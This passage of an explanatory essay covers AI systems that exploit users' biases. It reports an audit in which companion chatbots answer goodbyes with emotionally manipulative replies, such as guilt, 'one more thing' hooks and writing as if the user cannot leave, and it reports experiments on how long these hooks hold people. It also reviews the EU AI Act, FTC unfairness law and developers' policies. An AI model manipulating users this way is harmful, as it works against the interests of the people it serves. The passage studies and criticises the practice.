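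The click model can't distinguish the two groups, but the company could do so by emailing everyone a one-click cancellation link the next morning and seeing who uses it. This test would undercount mistakes because some people would never open the email. A company that refused to try it would have little basis for claiming that it protects customers from their impulses.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

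The best evidence that deployed AI products hold on to people who want to leave comes from companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of them. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app. The researchers judged that 374 of the 1,000 replies to these goodbyes from five of the apps used an emotionally manipulative tactic. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They found none from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation.

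About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might. In another 13%, the chatbot wrote as if the user couldn't leave without its permission, sometimes describing itself grabbing them. The audit doesn't show whether anyone at the companies intended this.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got an ordinary goodbye back stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. Those whose chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after one of five manipulative replies, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

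Curiosity is not in itself an error. Someone told there is one more thing has a reason to wait for it, and the chatbot takes advantage of them only if it has nothing worth telling them. The researchers asked people how they felt just after reading the reply, but not whether the rest of the conversation had been worth their time.

In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single reply from an imaginary app and asked what they would do. Replies in which the chatbot begged the user to stay or refused to let them go made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others. The promise of one more thing, the hook that had kept people longest, had no significant effect on either, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. If real customers behave the same way, concern for reputation will lead companies to choose subtler hooks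 rather than give up hooks altogether.

These hooks work on widely shared habits, and the study gives no evidence that the apps predicted which reply would hold a particular user. A test with a fixed set of prompts could easily miss such targeting, because a chatbot may behave badly only with the few users who are susceptible, as the simulated therapist did. *DarkBench* (2025), for example, uses 660 prompts to check chatbots for six undesirable patterns, including attempts to keep users talking and a preference for the developer's own products. Its published results cover models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now far out of date, but the method is still useful.

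### What the law covers

The lawyers Evans and Nance note in *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* that the European Union's first bans on AI practices took effect on 2 February 2025. One of them, Article 5(1)(a), concerns AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

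This ban isn't limited to any group, so it protects ordinary adults with ordinary biases. It also applies even if the company didn't intend to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

The main obstacle is probably the requirement of significant harm. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, says that financial harm counts and that regulators should consider its severity, scale, cumulative effects and reversibility. Each $30 loss is small and the company could refund it, but the cumulative loss across a million customers is $4.5 million. The company's lawyers could cite the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which call for a narrow reading of the bans because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Inside Privacy's *European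 Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission also accepts that personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", provided that it doesn't use the banned techniques or exploit vulnerabilities.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not cover being tired at half past eleven or prone to putting things off. The woman might qualify if she were deep in debt and the model had learned that people in debt give up sooner, but she would still have to show significant harm.

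Both bans apply to selling, putting into service or using a system that influences people in the prohibited ways, not to holding a model that predicts people's errors, so the company may train its click model and use it to plan staffing. The Commission does expect developers not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and to build safeguards into general-purpose chatbots. Other European laws still apply. Data protection law might stop the company from using the woman's records, and consumer law might forbid the hidden button even if the AI Act does not.

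In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test doesn't require consumers to belong to a vulnerable group either. When Calo wrote, very few cases specifically mentioned exploiting bias. The company would presumably argue that any customer could have clicked through to the second page, but its own forecast that 85% of people like the woman will leave without cancelling would be evidence against that argument.

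### What developers' own rules cover

AI developers have set some broader limits. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic instructs the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and not to manipulate users against their interests even if a business deploying it asks. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to use its services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Neither company limits these rules to listed groups or to cases of significant harm, so both would seem to cover a chatbot that invents a deadline to stop an ordinary adult from cancelling.

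The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses a larger danger, that someone could misuse a model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A cancellation page is far below that threshold. But this framework comes closest to regulating possession of a model, because it calls for safeguards once a model has the capability, before anyone has misused it.

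Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules cover what their models do and how customers use them, so the rules don't apply to a company that trains its own model. Such a model can be small; the network that imitated people in the game with two squares had only ten cells. The streaming company could build its click model without using a large developer's system.
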